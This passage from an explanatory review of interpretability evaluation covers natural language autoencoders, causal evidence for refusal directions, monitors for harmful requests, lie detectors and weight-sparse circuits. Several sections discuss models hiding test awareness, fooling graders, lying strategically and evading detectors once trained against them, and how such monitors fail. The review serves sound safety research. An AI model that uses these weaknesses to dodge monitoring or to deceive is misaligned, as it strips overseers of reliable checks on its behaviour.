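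The descriptions may not be good evidence of beliefs either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that something in the activations differs between the two situations. A representation of how artificial a prompt sounds would respond to the same changes, even if the model had no belief about being tested. To find out whether the representation affects behaviour, researchers would have to intervene on it, as Anthropic did by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5.

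A system card's conclusion may also depend on one detail, such as whether a model regarded deleting a file as routine or as concealment. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a score based on reconstructing activations could detect errors in such details. The score matched a description to the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases. But a true description scored higher than a similar one with one false claim only 60% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than chance.

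Training doesn't necessarily make the details more reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the usual training made NLA explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. In Anthropic's models, by contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was high but stayed roughly constant. They also concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the explanations are, so better scores on those tests don't show that an NLA provides information beyond what is in the transcript.

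A system card could address this by reporting what a careful reader would conclude from the transcript alone. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that most case studies in system cards lacked this comparison. They recommend stating which evidence was visible in the transcript and which came only from a tool. Readers could then see how much the tool had contributed, and agreement between the two kinds of evidence would still be useful.

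One defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to verify by other means. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this is much of an advantage when someone wants to explain a single behaviour. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with an NLA, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess what the causes were. For every behaviour, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and may have made the causes easier to guess. The experiment also doesn't cover searches through thousands of transcripts for unnoticed behaviour.

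### How far the result applies

Anyone with access to the model can answer CHIVE's questions by running the edits, without an interpretability tool. Anthropic uses these tools mainly where it can't check the answer this way. One of the authors, commenting on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a repost of the summary, writes that the test therefore favours methods that look only at inputs and outputs. He is more optimistic about interpretability tools in cases where those methods struggle. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it would be very hard to build a scenario realistic enough to check this. A model might also give answers with flaws that are too subtle for people to notice but are represented in its activations.

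The behaviours in CHIVE are also simpler than those in system cards. Most are things like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas a system card may describe a model writing code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviour may be represented more clearly in the activations. Another commenter suggests that many of CHIVE's behaviours could be learned correlations that involve little processing for a tool to detect. In one case, Qwen had to choose two television shows from a list. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show came first, but in only 4 when it came last. Perhaps lists in the training data usually begin with the best show.

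The author who commented still considers the test fair, and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability. In the television example, a tool could have helped by showing that the model gave unusual attention to the first item. Qwen's written reasoning didn't help, because it gave the show's popularity as the reason for the choice. The blog post adds that failure on simple behaviours, whose causes can be checked, is not encouraging for using the tools on complicated behaviours whose causes nobody can check.

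Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. But they advise treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only suggestive. Ideally, researchers would test such a claim by changing the prompt or the activations, although it is often hard to design a change that affects only the supposed cause.

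## Can the intended use decide which causal evidence is needed?

Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs have all helped auditors find planted flaws, but none of them helped agents predict how an edit would change a model's behaviour. This may be because the two tasks depend on different claims. An auditor may need only a clue that a model has something to do with gold, while predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what causes the behaviour. Several researchers have proposed that a tool's intended use should decide how much causal evidence it needs.

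*What's Your Use Case?* (Reber, Garbacea and Veitch, 2023) makes an early version of this proposal. People may be unable or unwilling to write down a complete causal account of a model, let alone test one, so the paper splits the goal of a mechanistic explanation into separate claims, each with its own kind of test. It takes its categories from the causal hierarchy, computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, and treats the tests as objectives that a tool could learn from data. Under such a scheme, one person might need to know only that a direction in a model's activations predicts refusals, and another only that changing the direction changes refusals. Neither would have to establish that the direction "is the refusal mechanism".

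### Pearl's ladder

The hierarchy has three levels, usually called rungs. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a model that either refuses a request (y = 1) or complies (y = 0). In their example, h is the activation at one layer.

- Association: do refusals go together with certain activations? They do if p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that knowing the activation changes the probability of a refusal.
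- Intervention: does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? A researcher replaces h with another value, h̃, lets the rest of the model run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The "do" marks a value that somebody has set instead of observed.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt with which the model complied, would it have refused if the activation had been h̃?

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. The difference between association and intervention is familiar from probes, but the one between intervention and counterfactual is easier to miss. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, and 60 after a researcher adds a steering vector. Perhaps 40 requests switched from compliance to refusal, or perhaps 50 did and 10 switched the other way. The average effect is the same in both cases, so she can't infer from it what the vector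 would have done to any particular request.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. In medicine, such claims are hard to verify because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But a language model can process the same prompt twice. If a developer has saved the prompt and the random numbers that selected each token, she can rerun the conversation with one activation changed and see the result. She still has to decide what else should stay the same, including whether to let a backup component react to the change. Joshi and colleagues also raise this problem, and leave open when activation patching gives a genuine counterfactual answer.

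They want researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the research question, before choosing a test. For a probe, this might be how accurately a classifier can read a concept from an activation. For a steering vector, it might be the change in the refusal rate when someone adds the vector at a given strength. Researchers could describe either result as "the model represents refusal", but neither quantity can be calculated from the other.

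An experiment can fall short by being on too low a rung, as when a researcher uses a probe to support a claim about causes. It can also be on the right rung but produce results that fit several explanations, in which case the estimand is not identifiable. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. They use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish.

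### One refusal direction, three uses

In an invented example, a developer studies a model whose activation has two parts. The first, h₁, is 1 if a request mentions weapons and 0 otherwise. The second, h₂, is 1 if the model classifies the request as harmful and 0 otherwise. The model refuses whenever h₂ exceeds 0.4. In her data, every harmful request mentions weapons and no harmless request does, so the activation is always (1, 1) or (0, 0). She doesn't know what the two numbers mean, and is considering three directions linked to refusal. An activation's score is its component along the chosen direction.

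Later, a user disguises a request for instructions for making a weapon as a scene in a play. The model complies, and its activation is (1, 0).

| Direction | Separates refused from answered requests in her data | Adding one unit to a harmless request causes refusal | Score in the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, (1, 0) | Yes | No | 1 |
| Mixture, (1, 1)/√2 | Yes | Yes | 0.71 |
| Harm, (0, 1) | Yes | Yes | 0 |

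Suppose she wants a monitor that sends requests to a human moderator if the model is likely to refuse them. The claim that the score predicts refusals among the requests her service receives is about an association, so it doesn't matter whether the direction causes refusals. She can test the claim by counting misses and false alarms on a sample of real requests, including unfamiliar kinds, and comparing the results with those of a classifier that reads only the text. The risk is that accuracy drops on new requests. For example, the weapons direction would flag a historian's question about muskets, with activation (1, 0), and miss a request for help with fraud, with activation (0, 1).

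A similar failure has occurred in a real model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an SAE feature for refusal, identified from chat conversations, failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

But the developer also has to be clear about whether she wants to predict refusals or catch harmful requests. In the incident, the harm direction scored 0, correctly predicting that the model would comply, while the weapons direction would have raised an alarm. If she wants to catch harmful requests, the harm direction is the worse monitor in this case, even though the model uses it, because it misses the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

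If she wants to change the model's behaviour instead, she needs to show that adding the direction makes the model refuse more of the harmful requests it now answers, without doing much else. Testing this requires an intervention. She should try it on new requests and measure how often the model refuses harmless ones and whether its other answers get worse. She should then compare the results with those from a random direction of equal length and from a simple instruction to refuse. The weapons direction fails because it has no effect on refusals. The mixture passes the basic test, but it also raises h₁. If another part of the model uses h₁ to choose a topic, the model might start talking about weapons when someone asks about fraud. Lee and colleagues report that the effects of steering vary widely between inputs, and that on some inputs it fails or has unintended consequences.

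Even a vector that works well is only what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". Before concluding that the model itself uses the direction to represent a concept, they would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of input, is specific to that concept, and combines predictably with the model's other computations. A developer who only wants more refusals doesn't need this evidence, as long as she tests for side effects.

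Explaining the incident is harder. The claim is now that the model complied because the disguise kept it from detecting a harm it would otherwise have detected. To test this, the developer can first remove the disguise and check that the score rises and the model refuses. She can then rerun the disguised request with the score restored to that higher level, which should also produce a refusal. Finally, she can rerun it with equally large changes in random directions, which usually should not produce a refusal.

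The weapons direction fails this test because its score is 1 with or without the disguise. The harm direction passes, since removing the disguise raises its score from 0 to 1. The mixture also passes. Its score is 0.71 with the disguise and 1.41 without it. Restoring the higher score adds 0.5 to each part of the activation, which becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the model refuses. But the mixture would mislead her, because 0.71 is half the usual score for a refused request. She might conclude that the model half recognised the harm, when it hadn't recognised it at all and the whole score came from the mention of weapons. She could discover the mistake with the question about muskets, which also scores 0.71 but contains no harm. A counterfactual test is therefore not enough without inputs on which the two features vary separately.

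Chance can also mislead her. If she hasn't saved the random numbers and the model refuses the disguised request in 70% of reruns even without the restored score, a single refusal after restoring it is weak evidence that the score made the difference. Even a clear result would show only that failing to recognise the harm was one cause of the incident, since a stricter system prompt might also have prevented it.

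### How precisely must a tool identify a feature?

The mixture was good enough to produce refusals but not to explain the incident. Joshi and colleagues propose a general version of this point, a list of the weakest form of identification that each task needs:

| Task | Minimum requirement | What the tool may leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | Affine | Any reversible linear mixture of the features, plus a shift |
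| Steering | Blockwise | Mixtures within the group of features for one concept |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | Only the order and scale of the features |

Suppose a model has separate features for the firmness of a refusal, its politeness and its topic, and a tool returns two mixtures, a = firmness + topic and b = firmness − topic. These are good enough for a classifier, which can recover firmness as (a + b)/2, but poor for steering, because increasing a alone also changes the topic. A tool that mixed firmness with politeness but kept both separate from the topic might be acceptable for steering, if the developer doesn't mind that firmer refusals are also more polite. Editing knowledge would need a finer separation, because changing the country a model assigns to a city, for example, must not change the city's language.

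The list is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues ask which weaker requirements are enough for reliable steering or editing in practice. An affine guarantee means only that some direction separates the two classes, and a particular set of training examples may not lead a researcher to it. In the developer's data, all three directions separated the classes perfectly, but two would have failed on new requests.

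Joshi and colleagues discuss sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers each concept separately, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it will recover neither. Researchers who rely on the proof therefore need to check whether the concepts they care about always change together in their data.

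The list doesn't include explaining a past incident, and even elementwise identification would not be enough for that, because a tool could recover a feature exactly even if the model never uses it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are about the representation, and that showing the model computes with it requires an intervention.

### Do published claims match their evidence?

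A reader can choose the right kind of evidence only if a paper's claims are clear. To check how often they are, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. They assigned each claim two rungs, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording suggests. They counted "correlates with" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

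Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than their method. The gap was usually one rung, as when a researcher uses activation patching and reports having found "the circuit". For 12.4% of claims it was two rungs, as when a researcher uses a probe and reports what a model "encodes". Such claims were as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space can't be the reason. Circuit studies had the highest rate, averaging 64% of the claims in each paper, and applied work had the lowest, at 35%.

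These percentages depend heavily on which model classifies the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, with some human oversight. When seven language models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. The models' agreement about the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly below the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. The researchers chose the papers to cover the main types of method, not at random.

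The mapping from words to rungs is also open to dispute. Researchers often write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can read the concept, and "the circuit" may mean only the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues excluded the gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They also classify "X encodes Y" inconsistently, putting it on the rung of association in their checklist for other researchers but on the counterfactual rung in their audit.

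The audit is therefore decent evidence that much of the field's wording can be read as claiming more than the experiments support. It isn't evidence that the experiments are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it that way. For example, one paper they studied closely described a learned algorithm in very strong terms, and several other groups had independently confirmed its findings.

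Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its results would support a causal conclusion. The papers tended to offer scores such as faithfulness, completeness or the effect of an ablation as causal support, without saying what would have to be true for those scores to single out one explanation. Two human coders saw the same pattern in a sample of 30, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, how they intend to identify the cause and what they are assuming, then test at least one assumption and explain what would follow if it failed. For the indirect-object circuit, this might mean stating that its score of 87% assumes mean ablation, and reporting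 how the score changes under resampling.

### From a broad goal to a specific test

Unlike the developer's three uses, most stated goals are too vague to imply particular claims. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that "debugging" and "trust" are too broad for anyone to test whether a tool achieves them. They compare interpretability tools to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but a doctor can't judge a patient's overall health from either.

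They sort existing methods into eight groups by technical objective, such as measuring how much each input feature mattered or finding a small change that would alter the prediction. They then try to connect these objectives to narrow "target use cases". Most of these connections are still missing, and they want researchers and users to work together to establish them.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. The researchers learn from talking to her that she is worried about spurious correlations, specifically that the model may report a tennis racket because there is a person in the photograph. That worry gives them a question that a tool could answer. Chen and colleagues treat objects that seldom appear together as a separate case, where there are fewer photographs to show whether the model relies on one object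 to detect the other.

Next, the team checks whether it needs an interpretability tool at all. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people making decisions with an AI system, in which the model's confidence was a competitive alternative to dedicated explanations. The team chooses methods and tests them only if simple diagnostics fail. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a similar procedure, in which researchers use easy-to-run but noisy tests to narrow down the candidates before running a study with real users.

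Few people seem to choose tools this way. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, put more weight on what happens after a tool produces its output. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade work on concreteness, which is how exactly it specifies the action, and validation, which is how well the evidence shows that the action helps. A paper suggesting that a refusal direction "could inform safety research" would score low on both. A paper would score high if it specified the layer and steering strength, and showed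 that fewer jailbreaks succeeded without harming the model's other abilities. Their criteria for success include outperforming prompting and fine-tuning, and working on large models and realistic data.

Even researchers who share this aim have much room to improve. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

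Orgad and colleagues also treat a successful application as evidence that a finding is real, but that evidence may not apply to another use. The developer's mixture could meet their criteria for steering if its side effects were small. If she then used it to explain the incident, she would trust a wrong explanation because the steering had worked.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they link each property to a use. Falsifiability is for repairing a known fault, because a repair needs a claim about the fault's cause that could be proved wrong. Reproducibility is for detecting a bad mechanism behind a plausible answer. Predictiveness is for anticipating failures.

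Their example of a bad mechanism is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. The translation is acceptable, but the model may have assumed that doctors are men. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model chooses "el", and in the available data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to the profession, in which case the model is biased, or to explicit information about gender, in which case it isn't. As with the developer's problem with weapons and harm, only sentences outside that data, such as ones about men who aren't doctors, can distinguish the two.

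These properties are only loosely matched to uses, though. A repair also has to work when someone else repeats it, and a claim about a hidden mechanism has to be falsifiable before anyone can reproduce a test of it. Lee and colleagues in effect apply one demanding standard to all uses, and they think much current work fails it. Interventions on a feature often affect several behaviours, work on one input but not on a similar one, or produce the same change as interventions on very different features.

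These proposals complement each other more than they conflict. Chen and colleagues give the most detailed procedure for narrowing a use, but no rule for how much causal evidence that use requires. Pearl's ladder provides such a rule, once someone has worked out which claim the use depends on. Moshkovitz and colleagues arrive at a similar division. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, and say the use determines whether an explanation must also be complete or robust. They allow an explanation to be faithful to one property of behaviour instead of the whole model, so a monitor that is only claimed to predict refusals would not need to show how the model produces them.

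### Where the stated use is not enough

People sometimes use a tool for a purpose they haven't tested it for. Suppose the developer's monitor has worked well for months, and her company decides to train the next model to produce high scores on harmful requests. The original test didn't show that the score controls refusals, so training could raise the scores without making the model refuse more often. Or an investigator might treat the monitor's logs as a record of what the model recognised. The evidence that justified the monitor supports neither use, but because the tool hasn't changed, people may not notice that it needs a new test. Findings also reach readers their authors did not have in mind. Joshi and colleagues deliberately judged a paper's wording by what a policymaker might take from it, even if the paper qualified the claim elsewhere.

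Even when the intended use is fixed, someone still has to define the behavior being tested. For refusal, they must decide whether a model refuses if it gives a warning and then answers, or if it leaves out only the most dangerous step. Two developers who define refusal differently could find different directions, and each direction could pass every test on its developer's own labels. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that causal inference begins only after somebody has made such choices. It argues that a researcher can't avoid them by adding mathematical assumptions, such as that the underlying variables are independent, because she can judge those assumptions only by looking at examples where she already knows what the right result looks like. The post recommends publishing the labelling procedure in ordinary language, with evidence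 that people checked it, so that others can dispute the definition.

Exploratory research has no intended use to state. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that claim to help somebody, not research intended to advance the science of deep learning. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative, and Joshi and colleagues accept that methods without guarantees may be good enough for it. A researcher who finds that ablating a direction lowers the refusal rate on 500 prompts can still state that estimand without knowing what anyone will do with the result. But she can't say how much evidence is enough, because that depends on which errors would matter.

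Orgad and colleagues give an example of a finding that was later used in ways its paper had not proposed. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described a transformer's MLPs as memories that store pairs of keys and values. They proposed no application to test, but later researchers drew on the description to develop methods for editing what a model knows. Knowledge editing has the strictest requirement on Joshi and colleagues' list, but a standard based on the original paper's stated use would not have imposed it.

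## Does practical success make causal understanding unnecessary?

When people can try a tool on the job they want it for, they can count its mistakes and decide whether to use it. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants tools for AI systems that don't exist yet, so it has to test them on proxy tasks and hope the results carry over to those systems. Critics reply that nobody can justify this hope without knowing why a tool worked, which is the causal question that practical testing seemed to avoid.

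### The argument from identifiability

Joshi and colleagues argue that the pragmatic approach assumes what it is trying to do without. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers treat success on a proxy task as evidence that a tool will succeed at a different goal.
2. A tool can succeed on the proxy task for several reasons.
3. Some of those reasons would let it succeed at the goal too, and others would not.
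4. Success on the proxy task doesn't by itself reveal which reason applies.

Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the goal only if the evidence also rules out explanations under which the tool would succeed at the proxy task but fail at the goal. Joshi and colleagues call this an identifiability requirement. More than one explanation can remain, as long as they all lead to the same conclusion about the goal.

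A test can be informative without ruling out every alternative. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that a new detector responds to lying, a 40% chance that it responds to something that merely accompanies lying in the test, and a 20% chance that it doesn't work at all. The detector passes, as it would in either of the first two cases but not the third. The chance that it responds to lying therefore rises from 40% to 50%. But the two remaining possibilities are still equally likely, and passing more tests of the same kind won't change that.

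The argument also doesn't require the extra evidence to come from inside the model. Joshi and colleagues count both stress tests and interventions as evidence, so a researcher might rule out a bad explanation just by choosing better test cases.

They illustrate the argument with the SAE probes that did worse than ordinary probes under distribution shift. They attribute this to the training data, which did not determine which features should carry over to new inputs, rather than to SAEs themselves. But ordinary linear probes have no guarantee of identifiability either, and in Smith and colleagues' experiment one was almost perfect on unfamiliar requests. The missing guarantee therefore can't explain why the SAE probes did worse. Moreover, researchers found the weakness through a practical test on shifted data.

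Joshi and colleagues accept that methods often work without guarantees. For example, concepts that researchers extracted from a neural network have helped chess grandmasters improve. But they also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. Before a safety-critical deployment, they want to know which assumption to check and what will go wrong if it is false.

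### A lie detector that catches only admissions

Google DeepMind warns of the same danger in its account of the pragmatic approach. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of these admissions but fail on strategic deception.

With invented numbers, suppose 95% of the lies in the test contain an admission, but only 10% of real lies do. The share of lies that a detector catches is

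D = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₀,

where a is the share of lies that contain an admission, h₁ is the share of those lies that it catches, and h₀ is the share of the other lies that it catches. If it catches every lie with an admission and no others, h₁ is 1 and h₀ is 0. Its detection rate is then 95% in the test and 10% in real use.

A better detector might catch 95% of lies whether or not they contain an admission. It would also score 95% in the test, so the overall score can't distinguish it from the bad one. But among 1,000 test lies, 50 contain no admission. The bad detector misses all 50, and the better one catches about 48. A researcher could find the problem by scoring these 50 lies separately, without looking at activations. If every lie in the test contained an admission, the researcher couldn't find the problem through any analysis of the scores.

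But a researcher has to suspect that admissions matter before scoring the lies separately. An explanation of what the detector responds to could give them a reason to suspect it. The explanation would also let them use the formula to predict performance elsewhere, by keeping h₁ and h₀ and putting in a new value of a. Joshi and colleagues point to transportability, a branch of causal inference that studies when such calculations are valid. This calculation would fail if real lies also differed from test lies in some other way that affected the detector.

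### Goodhart's law

The gap between a proxy task and its goal can widen as researchers improve their score on the proxy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In another invented example, a team tries a change to its lie detector, and the shares of lies with admissions stay the same.

| Version | Catches lies with an admission | Catches other lies | Test | Real use |
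|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 70% | 89% | 72% |
| New | 100% | 20% | 96% | 28% |

The team keeps the new version because it scores seven points higher on the test, but its real detection rate falls by more than half. This can happen without any cheating, because the test gives so little weight to lies without admissions that a small gain on other cases outweighs missing most of those lies.

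Google DeepMind says researchers should regularly look for flaws in their own proxies by asking how a method could score well without achieving the goal, what the score leaves out, and what happens on different data. It also states doubts about several proxies it likes. The vectors that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests may have suppressed its recognition of fiction instead. Searching for suspicious training documents worked in Marks and colleagues' auditing game, but Google DeepMind is unsure whether it would reveal a real hidden goal. It also says a researcher could reasonably hold off on lie detection until there are better examples of models lying naturally.

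So the pragmatists accept most of Joshi and colleagues' premises, but they have no rule for telling when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. They tell researchers to adjust or replace the proxy when that happens. In the example, though, the team could notice the problem only by collecting more lies without admissions, and it would have no reason to do so while its test score was rising.

### Falsifiable predictions

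Google DeepMind also wants researchers to turn claims of understanding into predictions that could fail. In one project it supervised, researchers studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a model's next-token predictions before and after this training. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and revisit an earlier step. When the researchers let the original model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering its work.

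This suggested that the original model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. If so, prompting the skill at the right times should recover much of the benefit of the training. The researchers built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. At those points, the researchers used a steering vector to make the original model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

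This is a causal claim with a causal test, though the test measures success at solving problems instead of faithfulness to a circuit. It also answers part of the blogger Yogesh's complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether a chosen metric improves, and fears that the second will crowd out the first. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, yet researchers who do it would be compared with people who don't. Google DeepMind insists on this comparison for new methods, but not for projects meant to explain something, so the reasoning project would count as a success even if other ways of comparing the two models worked just as well.

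But Google DeepMind also says that most safety-relevant contributions are about methods, because today's models differ too much from future ones for facts about today's models to be directly useful. On this view, most projects do have to beat a baseline, and Yogesh's worry applies to them.

### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, a few days after Google DeepMind announced its change of course, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao defends the older goal of completely understanding how neural networks work, and gives two main reasons.

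Behavioural evidence can fail to settle important questions, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and together they can be confusing or misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly, and often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making.

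The other reason is that very advanced AI will probably differ a lot from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes will break it. Gao compares working without this knowledge to fixing software by switching settings until the fault disappears, with no way of knowing when it will return.

A commenter on the post argues that pragmatic methods often look for a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which encourages models to produce the behaviour without the signal. In the lie-detector example, training could drive the share of lies with admissions towards zero, and the detection rate would fall with it. The commenter hopes that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the problem, but nobody yet has that understanding to test.

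Gao also disputes the idea that this research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model becomes. All existing techniques score exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and make them stricter as their results improve. This can discourage researchers from using stricter tests, because a result on one may look no more impressive than an old result on a weaker test. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

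This is a fair answer to the complaint about feedback, but the weaker tests are themselves proxies. They are useful only if methods that do well on them get closer to passing the strict tests, and we can't tell whether that is happening when every method scores zero on the strict tests.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence for Gao's programme comes from models that researchers trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and unrelated computations have fewer places to overlap.

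They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation over the model's whole training distribution. This is stricter than the method Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, which averaged over similar sentences.

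The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on general code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

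Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It has seven nodes and four connections. An attention head calculates

(opening brackets so far) / (tokens so far),

and a later head predicts two closing brackets if this average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.08 (an invented number). A nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens gives 0.10, so the model answers correctly. With 40 tokens it gives 0.05, and the model closes only one bracket. A flat list has one opening bracket, but a stray one in an earlier comment can raise the average to 2/22, or 0.09, and the model then closes two.

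Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made them. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is an example of the benefit claimed in Gao's post, because the researchers used their knowledge of how a method works to predict where it would stop working. A practical test on short lists would not have revealed the problem. Interchange interventions between lists of equal length would not have revealed it either, because the count and the average of brackets always rise and fall together when length is fixed. The weights showed that the head was averaging. Someone could also have discovered the mistake by trying longer lists, but would have needed a reason to try them.

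### What the sparse circuits leave unexplained

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most advanced models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train new models a downside, but one the team tolerates because the circuits are so clean. The team tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one, using small networks to translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark then changed the dense model's choice of mark as predicted. A similar change for colons had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

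The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even these were not isolated from the rest of the model. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to other parts, so the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

Gao and colleagues report that the circuits are also not fully faithful by the stricter standards of causal scrubbing. The circuits performed much worse with resampled activations than with averages. The researchers still prefer averages to activation patching between paired prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

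*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. A method that rewards small circuits can therefore find circuits that are small but wrong, which is the same Goodhart's law problem that a lie detector can have.

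### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains a model's behaviour on one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something different on other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore asked whether a short description could identify when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally handles.

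They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short computer programs, each a guess at what those places had in common, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a guess, the researchers restored the weight only where the program applied, then only where it didn't:

recovery = 1 − (loss when restored where it applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

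inverse = 1 − (loss when restored elsewhere − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the loss is 2.00 originally and 2.10 without the weight. (Real effects are far smaller.) If restoring the weight where the program applies brings the loss down to 2.01, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.08, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the program applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without that limit, a program that applies to every token would count as a good description of every weight.

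The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score was reliably high over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
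| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

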